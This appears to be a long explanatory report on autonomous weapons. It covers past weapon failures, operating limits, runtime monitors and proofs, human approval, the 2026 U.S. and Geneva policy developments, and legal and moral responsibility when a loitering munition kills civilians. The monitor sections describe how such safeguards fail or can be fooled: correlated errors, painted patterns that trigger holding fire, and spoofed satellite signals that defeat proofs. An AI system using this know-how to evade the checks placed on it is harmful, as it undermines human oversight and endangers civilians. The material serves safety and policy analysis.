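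In the cases with official inquiries, the correct decision was not in doubt. Patriot should have engaged the Scud but not the Tornado, and the *Vincennes* would have held fire if its captain had known that the aircraft was an airliner. The inquiries show that weapons can fail badly even when the correct decision is easy to state. They do not show whether engineers can specify the hard legal judgements about proportionality, which played little part in these cases.

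Several of these failures came after warnings. The Army had the Israeli data two weeks before the Dhahran attack. Exercises had exposed the weakness in the identification equipment long before the Tornado was lost, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Hawley had described the dangers of automatic mode in an unpublished paper 11 years before the invasion of Iraq, and he says some operational tests had since produced the same kinds of incident. More scenarios would have produced more warnings, but the Army also needed someone with the authority to restrict how crews used Patriot until engineers had dealt with the warnings it already had.

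## Restricting the weapon to situations that were designed for and tested

A limit in the software, such as a compulsory restart after eight hours, would have worked better than the warning about Patriot's "very long run times". Engineers can apply the same idea to targeting. They choose some of the situations the loitering munition might meet, then specify and test its correct decisions for those. In all other situations, the munition holds fire or refers the decision to a human.

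The conditions that define this set are the weapon's operating limits. For the munition, they might be armoured vehicles only, 16 square kilometres of open country, one hour, daylight, and nobody but the crew within 200 metres of the target. If *L* is the set of situations within the limits, the program must take the correct action *c*(*s*) for every *s* in *L*. Engineers don't have to work out *c*(*s*) for situations outside *L*. The method works only if the software can detect when a situation is outside *L* and holding fire there does little harm.

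### How limits shrink the task

The earlier count of situations had twelve factors with six values each, or 2.2 billion combinations. Suppose a commander uses the munition over only one kind of terrain, in two kinds of light and two kinds of weather. The total falls by a factor of 6 × 3 × 3 = 54, to about 40 million, and the computer's running time falls from 25 days to 11 hours. If nobody but the tank's crew is in the area, the factors for who else is nearby and how far away they are can also be removed, which leaves 1.1 million combinations and a running time of 19 minutes.

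With 22 factors, the same limits would still leave about 2,100 years of simulation. The limits help more reliably by letting testers concentrate on fewer settings. If testers spread 30,000 tests evenly over 20 settings, each setting gets 1,500, and passing all of them supports a failure rate below 1 in 500 in that setting. If testers run all 30,000 tests in one setting, passing all of them supports a rate below 1 in 10,000.

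A well-chosen area also makes the classifier's flags more reliable. In the earlier example, where 100 of 10,000 objects were targets, only 32% of flags were correct. On a stretch of road with 50 targets among 200 objects, the same classifier would produce about 47 correct flags and 3 wrong ones, so 94% would be correct. The commander needs recent reconnaissance to know that the road has such a high proportion of targets.

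A short mission gives the situation less time to change. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the area at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a one-hour mission is 1 − e^(−1/4), or 22%. During a ten-minute mission it is 4%, but the munition may not find a tank that quickly.

A commander can limit the terrain and time of day by choosing where and when to launch, but can't keep every civilian out of an area the enemy controls. A munition restricted to attacking tanks may still encounter other vehicles, so its software must recognise that lorries, tractors and ambulances are not targets.

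### A ship's gun and a drone over a town

Phalanx, the gun that defends ships, shows how much the surroundings matter.

| | Phalanx at sea | Loitering munition over a town |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a target | Speed and course, which radar measures directly | Appearance and behaviour, which software must interpret |
| Other objects nearby | Usually few | Buses, ambulances, people on foot |
| Civilians in danger | Usually none | Often many |
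| Time to decide | Seconds | Often minutes |
| Cost of holding fire | Possibly the ship and its crew | Usually one missed tank |

The factors in the top three rows make Phalanx's correct decision much easier to specify. "Attack anything closing on the ship at missile speed" is close to a complete rule in an empty sea, and the crew can switch the gun off when friendly aircraft approach. Mistakes still happen. In 1991, the US battleship *Missouri* released chaff, metal strips that confuse radar. A Phalanx on the US frigate *Jarrett* fired at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit the *Missouri*.

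In the last two rows, the munition has the easier task because it has time to circle back or refer the decision to an operator, and it can usually give up a doubtful target with little loss. But over a town, doubtful cases may be so common that a munition programmed for caution would hardly ever attack. An army could reasonably decide to use it only in open country, even though the same software would run in both places.

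### Detecting an unfamiliar situation

A runtime monitor is a program that checks conditions while the weapon operates and blocks the main software's commands when one fails. Arkin's ethical governor was a prototype of this kind. A monitor for the area and the one-hour limit needs only a position and a clock.

Those checks would not stop an attack on a tank under a sheet-metal shed, in the right area and at the right time, although nobody had trained the classifier on sheds. Engineers can add a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images. One common design works like this:

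1. Before the mission, engineers run the training images through the neural network and store the internal numbers that it calculates for each one.
2. In flight, the network calculates the same kind of numbers for each new image.
3. The monitor measures how far the new numbers are from the nearest stored ones.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the munition holds fire or asks a human.

Suppose 10 of 500 engagements are unfamiliar, in line with the earlier estimate of 2%. The monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the others.

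| | Stopped | Allowed to continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Familiar | about 25 | about 465 | 490 |

Among the engagements that continue, the monitor reduces the unfamiliar share from 2% to about 0.2%. That is a large improvement, though the monitor also stops one familiar engagement in twenty. A stricter threshold might catch the last unfamiliar case, but it would also stop more familiar ones.

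How much harm the monitor prevents depends on which case it misses. Suppose the classifier would make a wrong attack in 2 of the 10 unfamiliar engagements. If the monitor's misses were unrelated to the classifier's errors, the expected number of wrong attacks would fall from 2 to 0.2. But the monitor may also rate an object as familiar when the classifier mistakes it for a tank, especially if both use the same network's numbers. In the worst case, the engagement the monitor misses is one of those 2, and one wrong attack remains. An ambulance with mud over its markings could cause both to fail. If a crew were surrendering on the far side of a tank, the picture would be familiar and the monitor would not flag it.

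The 90% figure is also hard to establish. By the rule of three, testers need 30 trials in unfamiliar situations without a miss to show that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of them. They can only test situations they think of, such as sheds, fog and odd trailers.

An enemy who learns how the monitor works may also try to trigger it. Strange patterns painted on every tank could make the munition hold fire all day. For civilians, holding fire is a much better failure than a wrong attack, but the army would soon face pressure to loosen the monitor's threshold.

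### What a proof can guarantee

Engineers can prove some properties of a monitor mathematically, and a proof covers every input at once. Suppose an attack command can reach the steering controls only through a short piece of code with this rule:

> Pass the command only if the position is inside the area, enough time remains and no abort signal has arrived.

The code blocks a command from the neural network if any of the three conditions is false. Engineers can prove this without understanding the network, because the argument holds for every output the network could produce, which is more outputs than testing could ever cover. The proof requires that the network have no other path to the controls.

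The conditions need some care. If the munition is *d* metres from its target and dives at *v* metres a second, it must start the dive early enough to hit within the hour:

*t* + *d*/*v* ≤ 3,600,

where *t* is the number of seconds since launch. From 1,000 metres away at 50 metres a second, the last permissible moment is 3,580 seconds. If the navigation system can be wrong by *e* metres, the monitor must keep targets at least *e* metres inside the border. For a square area with four-kilometre sides, an error of 30 metres puts 3% of the area out of bounds, and an error of 300 metres puts 28% out of bounds.

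Every such proof rests on assumptions about the equipment. If the enemy sends false satellite signals that shift the calculated position by two kilometres, the code still follows its rule, but the munition can attack outside the area. A proof that treats the clock as perfect would not reveal that a timer restarts after a power fault, and a proof would reveal Patriot's rounding error only if the engineers had included the computer's actual arithmetic.

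The limit on bystanders is much harder to prove. Engineers can prove that the munition will not attack if its detector reports a person within 200 metres, but they cannot prove that the detector will report every person who is there, because nobody has a mathematical description of every image of a person. They have to test the detector to estimate how often it misses people.

For some neural networks, engineers can prove that changing each pixel of a particular image by up to a set amount would not alter the label. This protects against slight noise and some deliberate tampering. But the proof applies only to that image and those changes, and a metal shed in the scene would change many pixels by far more than the set amount.

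Engineers therefore have the strongest proof for limits on where and when the weapon can strike, and for its response to an abort signal. These guarantees limit the damage from errors that nobody can rule out. If the classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank, the munition can still destroy only that one object, inside the permitted area and within the permitted hour.

### When holding fire does harm

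Holding fire is a safe default only if the shot can be delayed. At Dhahran, 28 soldiers died after a Patriot battery failed to engage a Scud. Suppose ten missiles approach a ship whose gun has a monitor that wrongly stops 5% of engagements. If the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor stops at least one of the ten engagements is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten are a new type that the monitor treats as unfamiliar, it may stop every engagement.

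Engineers might program such a weapon to fire by default at unfamiliar objects that approach fast enough. Patriot had a default of that kind in 2003, and it contributed to the loss of friendly aircraft. Neither firing nor holding fire is a safe default everywhere. Designers have to decide which error is worse where the army will use the weapon, and that is one reason to approve a weapon for a particular use.

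The munition has a smaller version of this problem. If it holds fire, the tank may go on to shell a village. The munition also has to land somewhere with its explosive on board, so engineers must specify a safe place to crash or a way to disarm it. It cannot always stop an attack that has begun. In a near-vertical dive at 50 metres a second, a munition that can pull 2 g needs roughly 125 metres to level out. If the monitor detects a child in the last two seconds, the munition may be able to swerve but not level out in time.

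### Asking a human

A human operator could approve or reject the 34 or so engagements that the monitor stops, but this requires a working radio link, information that the munition lacks, and enough time.

One operator could easily handle one munition. But suppose an army launches 200, and each has five engagements in its hour. With the monitor above, about 67 of the 1,000 engagements would go to operators. At two minutes each, these would take 134 minutes, so the army would need at least three operators to handle them within the hour. A tank driving at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in two minutes, so it may reach a village before the operator answers.

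Only about 18 of the 67 requests would involve anything unfamiliar, so an operator may start to approve requests by habit. Testers could measure this by inserting requests that the operator should refuse.

Jamming causes a different problem because it is likely to coincide with other enemy action, so the munition may lose its link just when the enemy has put out decoys. Engineers must choose in advance what the munition does without a link, and for an attack on a tank in open country, holding fire is usually sensible. But an army that expects constant jamming would get few results from munitions that hold fire, and it might remove the requirement for human approval. The munitions would then attack without approval in the conditions where the software is least reliable.

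### What legal reviewers and officials must check

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer could find the munition lawful in open country with few civilians but unlawful in a town, and the approval would then include operating limits.

The reviewer can learn how an artillery shell behaves from its blast radius and accuracy. For the autonomous munition, the reviewer also needs evidence of which objects the software will attack, and retraining the software can make that evidence out of date. The treaty doesn't specify how much testing is enough or require a state to publish its review. Each state judges its own weapon, so even a careless review can satisfy the formal duty.

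The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its Department of Defense requires legal reviews in its directive on autonomous weapons. The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that there is a plan for realistic testing. Before fielding, they review the test results and check whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

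Testers must examine the weapon against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, engineers must test any further change to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The programme must also watch for changes in the surroundings that call for more testing. Officials must review the weapon again if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. Moving the munition from fields to towns would surely count as a substantial difference, since in the earlier example that move made it forty times as dangerous.

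These duties come close to the engineering method, but they don't specify a failure rate. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and makes one of the department's under secretaries responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Two honest review teams could therefore demand very different numbers of tests.

The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks and select only equipment, not people, as targets. This exemption fits the case for Phalanx, but it also seems to cover a Patriot battery guarding an air base, and Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for other weapons in urgent cases.

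### The order to revise the American directive

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The reviews are meant to keep pace with AI's changing capabilities.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former marine, fears that a quick revision of the directive could weaken testing and commanders' ability to use their own judgement. He quotes the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and its call to adapt commercial and open-source AI. In his letter, he warns of attacks on American troops, allies and civilians, and says an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that the host country closes its bases or airspace to US forces.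 He asks how the new directive would guard against this, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

The military argues that it should move quickly because its opponents are advancing too. In its revised targeting doctrine, NDTV reports, it argues that the pace of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not supply those guidelines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and robots is due to begin operating by October 2027.

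Speed can improve safety by correcting a known fault sooner. Cutting the weeks that a file waits for a signature loses no evidence about the weapon, but cutting live trials from 300 to 30 does. If the simulator matched reality in all 30 trials, we could conclude only that the two disagree at most 10% of the time, instead of at most 1% with 300 trials. The risk of the revision depends on which of these delays it removes.

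The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have finished one without announcing it, since it approved the new targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it publicly. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to the rules.

### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to write operating limits for autonomous weapons into a treaty. In 2021 it proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also suggested confining the weapons to situations where no civilians are present and requiring effective human supervision.

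In October 2023, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General jointly called for a treaty by 2026 that would include a ban on unpredictable weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023).

The ban's scope depends on what "predict" means. If a commander must know which object the weapon will hit, the ban covers any munition that searches for its own target, however simple its software. If the commander must know only the limits of the damage, the munition in the example might be acceptable, because the commander can predict that it will destroy at most one object, inside the area and within the hour, and can have test evidence of how often that object will be the wrong one.

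AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, which follows a distinct and predictable path. A bullet is more predictable than an autonomous munition because the shooter chooses its target. Artillery is also somewhat unpredictable, but armies accept it because they know roughly how far shells scatter. A workable ban on unpredictable weapons would need a similar standard for software, including how much evidence a state must have and what failure rate is too high.

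### The Geneva talks in 2026

The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) had moved a long way towards these proposals. It would have prohibited using a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also said states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly by itself, including through learning in use, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. Only the prohibition used mandatory language, while the detailed limits were recommendations.

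The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair telling delegates on 3 September 2026 that some states did not accept certain terms in one paragraph as agreed legal language. He had added explanations of the terms because many other states valued the paragraph. Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability the same day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the version that the group adopted a day and a half later no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design or development. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not attribute each deletion to a state.

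For engineers, the loss of the words "design and development" from the adopted text may matter as much as the loss of "predictability". Armies can set limits on area and time at launch, but years earlier someone has to build the monitor that enforces those limits. The text, which is not binding, still requires control and human judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict.

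Russia told a later meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained there that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and called for a protocol that separates acceptable from unacceptable weapons. China welcomed the report and supported developing further rules, without committing to particular limits.

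Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States prefers national guidelines and sought flexibility on human judgement. The United Nations transcript shows that Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it doesn't require constant human control in every phase of use, and that a weapon may act by itself within parameters a person has authorised. Switzerland had wanted the text to keep clear prohibitions and effective regulation. These positions leave room to agree on area and time limits, which are compatible with Turkey's reading, but much less room to agree on a standard of predictability.

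In November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting treaty negotiations. The Red Cross pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", which English-language reports also give as "elaborate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Within its two years, the expert group may also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

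The convention's members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, relays diplomats' claims that Russia obstructed the November talks while American delegates sought a text everyone could accept. It also notes that states went outside the convention to ban cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty without the main military powers could still bind its members, but it would not limit the weapons of states that stayed out.

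Even a binding instrument might not make a weapon's decisions much easier to specify if it only repeated the wording of the December draft. A "defined perimeter" could be one field or a whole province, and a limit on duration could be an hour or a month. For the limits to help, the drafters would have to set numbers, or require each state to set its own and justify them with test evidence.

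## Who is responsible when the software errs

Limits on area and time reduce the harm a munition can do, but it can still attack the wrong thing within those limits. Suppose 35 minutes after launch, in daylight and inside the set area, the loitering munition finds a farmer's flatbed lorry. The lorry carries a steel water tank, an irrigation pipe sticks out over the cab, and the farmer has hung netting over the load. The classifier gives the lorry a score of 0.97 for "tank", and the monitor detects nothing unfamiliar. The munition destroys the lorry, killing the farmer and his son. The specification did not mention such a load, and none of the 30,000 tests the munition passed included one.

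An engineer trained the classifier, a manufacturer sold the munition, an official approved it, a commander launched it, and a state used it in war. All of them may have followed the procedures that applied to them.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

The claim that no person can fairly be held responsible for some harms by autonomous systems is known as the responsibility gap. Applied to the lorry, the argument goes like this:

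1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice.
2. Nobody who built, approved or launched the munition could have predicted this attack, so nobody had that control.
3. The munition isn't responsible either, because blaming or punishing it would be pointless.
4. So nobody is responsible for the two deaths.
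5. The laws of war require someone to answer for every wrongful killing.
6. So armies must not use weapons that will regularly kill in this way.

The claims about control and prediction come from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the usual rule that an operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. The rule is fair because the manual tells the operator what to expect. If a man burns his house down while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks the rule fails for machines that keep learning after they are sold. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because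 the lifts had changed their own settings.

The munition's neural network does not change after approval, so engineers could show it the same picture repeatedly and get 0.97 every time. They controlled the program but did not know about the lorry. Matthias's argument partly applies here, because he also notes that nobody can inspect a neural network to see what it has failed to learn. But a weapon sold for destroying tanks that destroys a farm lorry is quite like the exploding candle, so his usual rule would make the manufacturer responsible.

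The philosopher Robert Sparrow added the claims about punishment and the laws of war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. Simpson and Müller (2015) set out his argument in *Just War and Robots' Killings* before rejecting it. On Sparrow's view, the designers are not responsible because they built a machine to act in ways they had not scripted, and the commander is not responsible because she is like an officer whose subordinate disobeys. The machine could be responsible only if it were complex enough to suffer, but then its life would have moral value too, and nothing would be gained by sending it to war in place of soldiers. Sparrow's argument fits the munition poorly, because the munition has no reasons for what it does and its program ran exactly as written.

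Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes a legal version of the argument. It concludes that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would escape criminal and civil liability in most cases, and it recommends a ban. Matthias accepted the responsibility gap but thought it unrealistic to give up such machines. *Mind the Gap* is about weapons without meaningful human control, so some of its conclusions may not apply to a munition whose commander has set the target, place and time.

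### Tolerances and accepted risks

Simpson and Müller reply to Sparrow by comparing nearly autonomous robots with child soldiers. Adults who hand a rifle to a child are negligent, even if the child is almost competent to use it, because they have given a dangerous task to someone unfit to do it. In the same way, commanders and politicians who send out a half-competent weapon are responsible for what it does.

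Less autonomous machines can be treated as engineered systems, like bridges. A bridge has a tolerance level, which is how reliable it must be under stated conditions, for example 100 years of use by vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If the engineer met a legal standard that was too lax, and had no reason to suspect this, the public is responsible for the standard. But if the bridge collapses in rain so heavy that it is expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have been a waste of money. On this view, harm may be nobody's fault when it happens outside the conditions the system was required to withstand.

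It is debatable whether the lorry falls outside those conditions. It was inside them, and somebody is responsible, if the munition had to be safe around "civilian vehicles on farmland", but it was outside them if the munition had to be safe only around a list of vehicle types. A manufacturer could then escape blame by writing a short list. Simpson and Müller can answer that the tolerance level is the reliability a system *ought* to have, whatever its written requirements. This lorry was much more predictable than the rain, because farmers carry tall loads and hang up netting when armed drones are about.

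For some products, a single failure cannot show whether the product met its tolerance. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that may cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug meets that limit. Suppose the munition may make a wrong attack in at most 1 engagement in 10,000, and an army has used it in 20,000. A munition that just meets the standard would have an 86% chance (1 − e⁻²) of making at least one wrong attack. The chance of six or more would be less than 2%, so six would be good evidence that somebody had fallen short. The army can do this calculation only if it records every engagement and finds out what the munition hit.

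The farmer never agreed to the risk and gained nothing from it. Simpson and Müller admit that what justifies imposing risks on such people is an open question. They hold that an army may use an autonomous weapon only if doing so distributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate how engineers design and build such weapons. The official who approved the munition therefore matters more in their argument than in Sparrow's, which covers only the designer, the commander and the machine.

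Others put the responsibility on whoever decides to use an unpredictable weapon. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich holds commanders responsible because they control that decision, but only if they had a real choice, meaning that launching risked harm and not launching did not. If the target were a tank shelling a village, not launching would also risk harm. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any gap in accountability comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology.

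This reply is convincing about who must explain the attack, but it doesn't establish that the person deserves blame. A commander who launches the munition knowing of a 1 in 10,000 risk has accepted that risk, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells fall short. If the risk was reasonable, he made no mistake. But he can accept only a risk he knows about, and in the earlier example the same munition failed in 1 engagement in 83 once the fighting moved into towns. If nobody told the commander that the tests were done in open country, the people who withheld that information carry much of the responsibility.

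### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish than moral responsibility. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation of the rules of armed conflict is a war crime. A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind.

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person is guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule applies. He intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He has knowledge if he is aware that a circumstance exists or that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events.

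The engineer did not mean to kill the farmer, but she may seem to have known that such a death would happen. In the earlier example, she can expect ten wrong attacks over 100,000 engagements, and the chance of none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A prosecutor could therefore argue that wrong attacks were certain to occur in the ordinary course of events.

The argument probably fails, because the relevant crime is intentionally *directing* an attack against civilians, which is different from knowing that civilians will die. Bombing an ammunition depot can be lawful even if the commander is sure that the blast will kill a civilian next door, provided the harm is not excessive. Car makers also know that some of their cars will kill people. The engineer would have put the chance of a wrong attack in any single engagement at 0.01%.

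Recklessness is a lower standard than intent. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. According to Just Security's *Genocide and intent to kill revisited*, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an attack on civilians could be wilful if it was deliberate or reckless. That case concerned Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. But the tribunal did not apply the Rome Statute, and in 2009 ICC judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba read Article 30 of that statute as excluding recklessness. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that judgments like Galić establish a rule of customary law for war crimes in general.

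*Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016), about a US air strike on a hospital in Afghanistan, gives a practical reason to keep recklessness separate from intent. If intent included recklessness, every commander who knowingly caused lawful collateral damage could be charged with intentionally attacking civilians, and a court might never consider whether the harm was proportionate. This is a serious objection to redefining "intentionally", but a separate offence of recklessly attacking civilians could avoid the problem by exempting proportionate attacks.

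The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that in September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US strike on the school in Minab was a war crime, because the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. That standard is much lower than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that failing to verify a target is not a war crime in itself, but a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. It describes the failures at Minab as so obvious that the people who chose the target could hardly deny intending an unlawful attack or knowingly accepting the risk of one.

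Even if recklessness is enough to make an engineer responsible, she is not reckless merely because she knows that unlisted situations exist. Everyone who designs a bridge, a drug or a car knows that. Whether she is reckless depends on what else she knows.

- If she ran representative tests, reported the failure rate and stated the limits, she took a small risk openly. That is hard to call reckless.
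- If she saw the classifier score loaded lorries as tanks and deleted those results, she could have named the situation, and the case against her is strong.
- If she knew that the army would use the munition in towns and that nobody had tested it there, she could not have named the situation that would go wrong. But she could have named the setting in which nobody knew the failure rate.

The last case shows that a person can be aware of a substantial risk without being able to describe the accident. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the risk was unjustified. The engineer also did not launch the attack, so the charge would probably be that she helped someone else commit a crime. Under the Rome Statute, a helper must generally act for the purpose of making the crime easier, and an engineer who hopes that her classifier will work has no such purpose.

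National military law may reach more people. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) quotes a writer named Orenstein, who considers Article 92 of the US military code more realistic than the Rome Statute. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a person culpably neglected a legal duty, not that the person meant to strike a school. A commander who ignored a written warning about loaded lorries could be guilty of such neglect. Article 92 would not ordinarily apply to civilians, who include the manufacturer's engineers and two of the three senior officials who approve an autonomous weapon before fielding.

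### The commander and the missing crime

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a war crime he did not order. He is guilty if he had effective control over his subordinates, knew or had reason to know that they were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or punish the subordinates. Human Rights Watch finds that each of these conditions fits autonomous weapons badly, even though such a weapon may look like a subordinate because it chooses targets within its orders.

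- A subordinate must have committed a crime. The munition has no state of mind, so it cannot commit one.
- The commander needs information alarming enough to justify an inquiry. Before the lorry, he had only a record of successful tests.
- He must be able to prevent or punish the crime. Nobody can punish a munition, and this one destroyed itself.
- He must have had effective control. Jamming or a fast dive may leave him no means of stopping the attack.

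The absence of a crime is the decisive difficulty, because better training or a better radio link would not change it. The other difficulties vary with the weapon. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines a weapon that keeps learning. It learned in the Caucasus that houses with certain features often hide snipers. In Sana'a, it destroys a similar house and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have ruled the house out as a sniper position, because glare from a glass building spoils the view from there at the hours when patrols pass. Nobody had programmed the weapon to consider glare. Three officers had sent such weapons into combat before without incident. Scherer argues that to predict the attack, an officer would have to know both how the model learns and what that particular unit had learned.

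The officer's task is easier with the munition because every copy has the same weights. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's mistake puts a commander on notice about others of the same make, and it should when their software is identical. A commander who hears about the lorry and launches 50 more munitions over the same farmland the next morning has a specific warning that he didn't have the day before.

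That warning still does not create a guilty subordinate. It is simpler to treat the commander as someone attacking with a weapon, like an officer who fires a howitzer. He then has his own duty to take feasible precautions, and ignoring the warning may breach it. Human Rights Watch replies that someone using an autonomous weapon is unlikely to have foreseen the civilian deaths. That is a good defence for the first lorry, but it is much weaker for the second, after the warning. Command responsibility also still applies between people. A colonel can be guilty if he knew that his captain was recklessly launching munitions into a crowded street and did nothing, provided the law treats the captain's act as a crime.

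### Suing the manufacturer

The farmer's family might want compensation more than a conviction. Under the law of negligence, they would have to show that the manufacturer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the deaths. Courts have often also required that the harm was foreseeable. As Scherer explains, courts in many American states now consider instead whether the defendant's actions created or increased the risk.

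Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Nobody foresaw a lorry carrying a water tank, a pipe and netting, but anyone could have foreseen that a civilian vehicle with an odd load might look like a military tank. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which would favour the family.

American courts sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable by using a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose 1,000 extra training pictures of loaded vehicles cost $50,000 and would have prevented five of the ten wrong attacks expected in a war. Even if each wrong attack did only $1 million of harm, the pictures would have prevented $5 million of harm.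 The manufacturer should have bought them if a reasonable engineer would have thought of loaded vehicles.

A claim that the product was defective has other problems. Human Rights Watch notes that a manufacturing defect is a departure from the design. This munition worked as designed, so it had no such defect. To prove a design defect, the family would need experts to explain the network and probably a safer alternative for comparison, which may not exist. A claim based on a missing warning would also be weak, because the general danger of such a weapon is already known and no one can predict exactly how it will fail.

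In the United States, the family would probably lose before a court considered any of this. In 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions.

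| Condition in *Boyle* | How the munition's maker might meet it |
|---|---|
| The government approved reasonably precise specifications | The army approved the target types, the test images and a limit of 2% wrong flags |
| The equipment conformed to them | The munition stayed within the limit on those images |
| The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not | The maker knew of no problem with loaded lorries |

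The court reasoned that choosing a military design involves trade-offs between safety and combat effectiveness, which are for the government to make. Contractors who had to pay for those choices would pass the cost on to the government.

The defence therefore rewards verification, checking that the weapon meets its specification, and leaves validation to the government. If the specification omits loaded lorries, the munition still conforms to it, and the omission protects the maker. The duty to warn doesn't change this, because it covers only dangers the supplier knows about. The court included the duty so that suppliers would not hide what they knew, but a supplier that avoids looking for dangers has none to report. A manufacturer that tests beyond the contract may find a problem, which it must then report or lose the defence.

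The *Boyle* defence may not cover some AI systems. The court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. If they happen to have hatches that open outwards, the government has made no decision about hatches, and the defence does not apply. Likewise, an army that buys a classifier off the shelf may have made no decision about how the software recognises lorries. It is also unclear whether approving a neural network's test scores counts as approving a "reasonably precise" design, since nobody in the government chose the weights.

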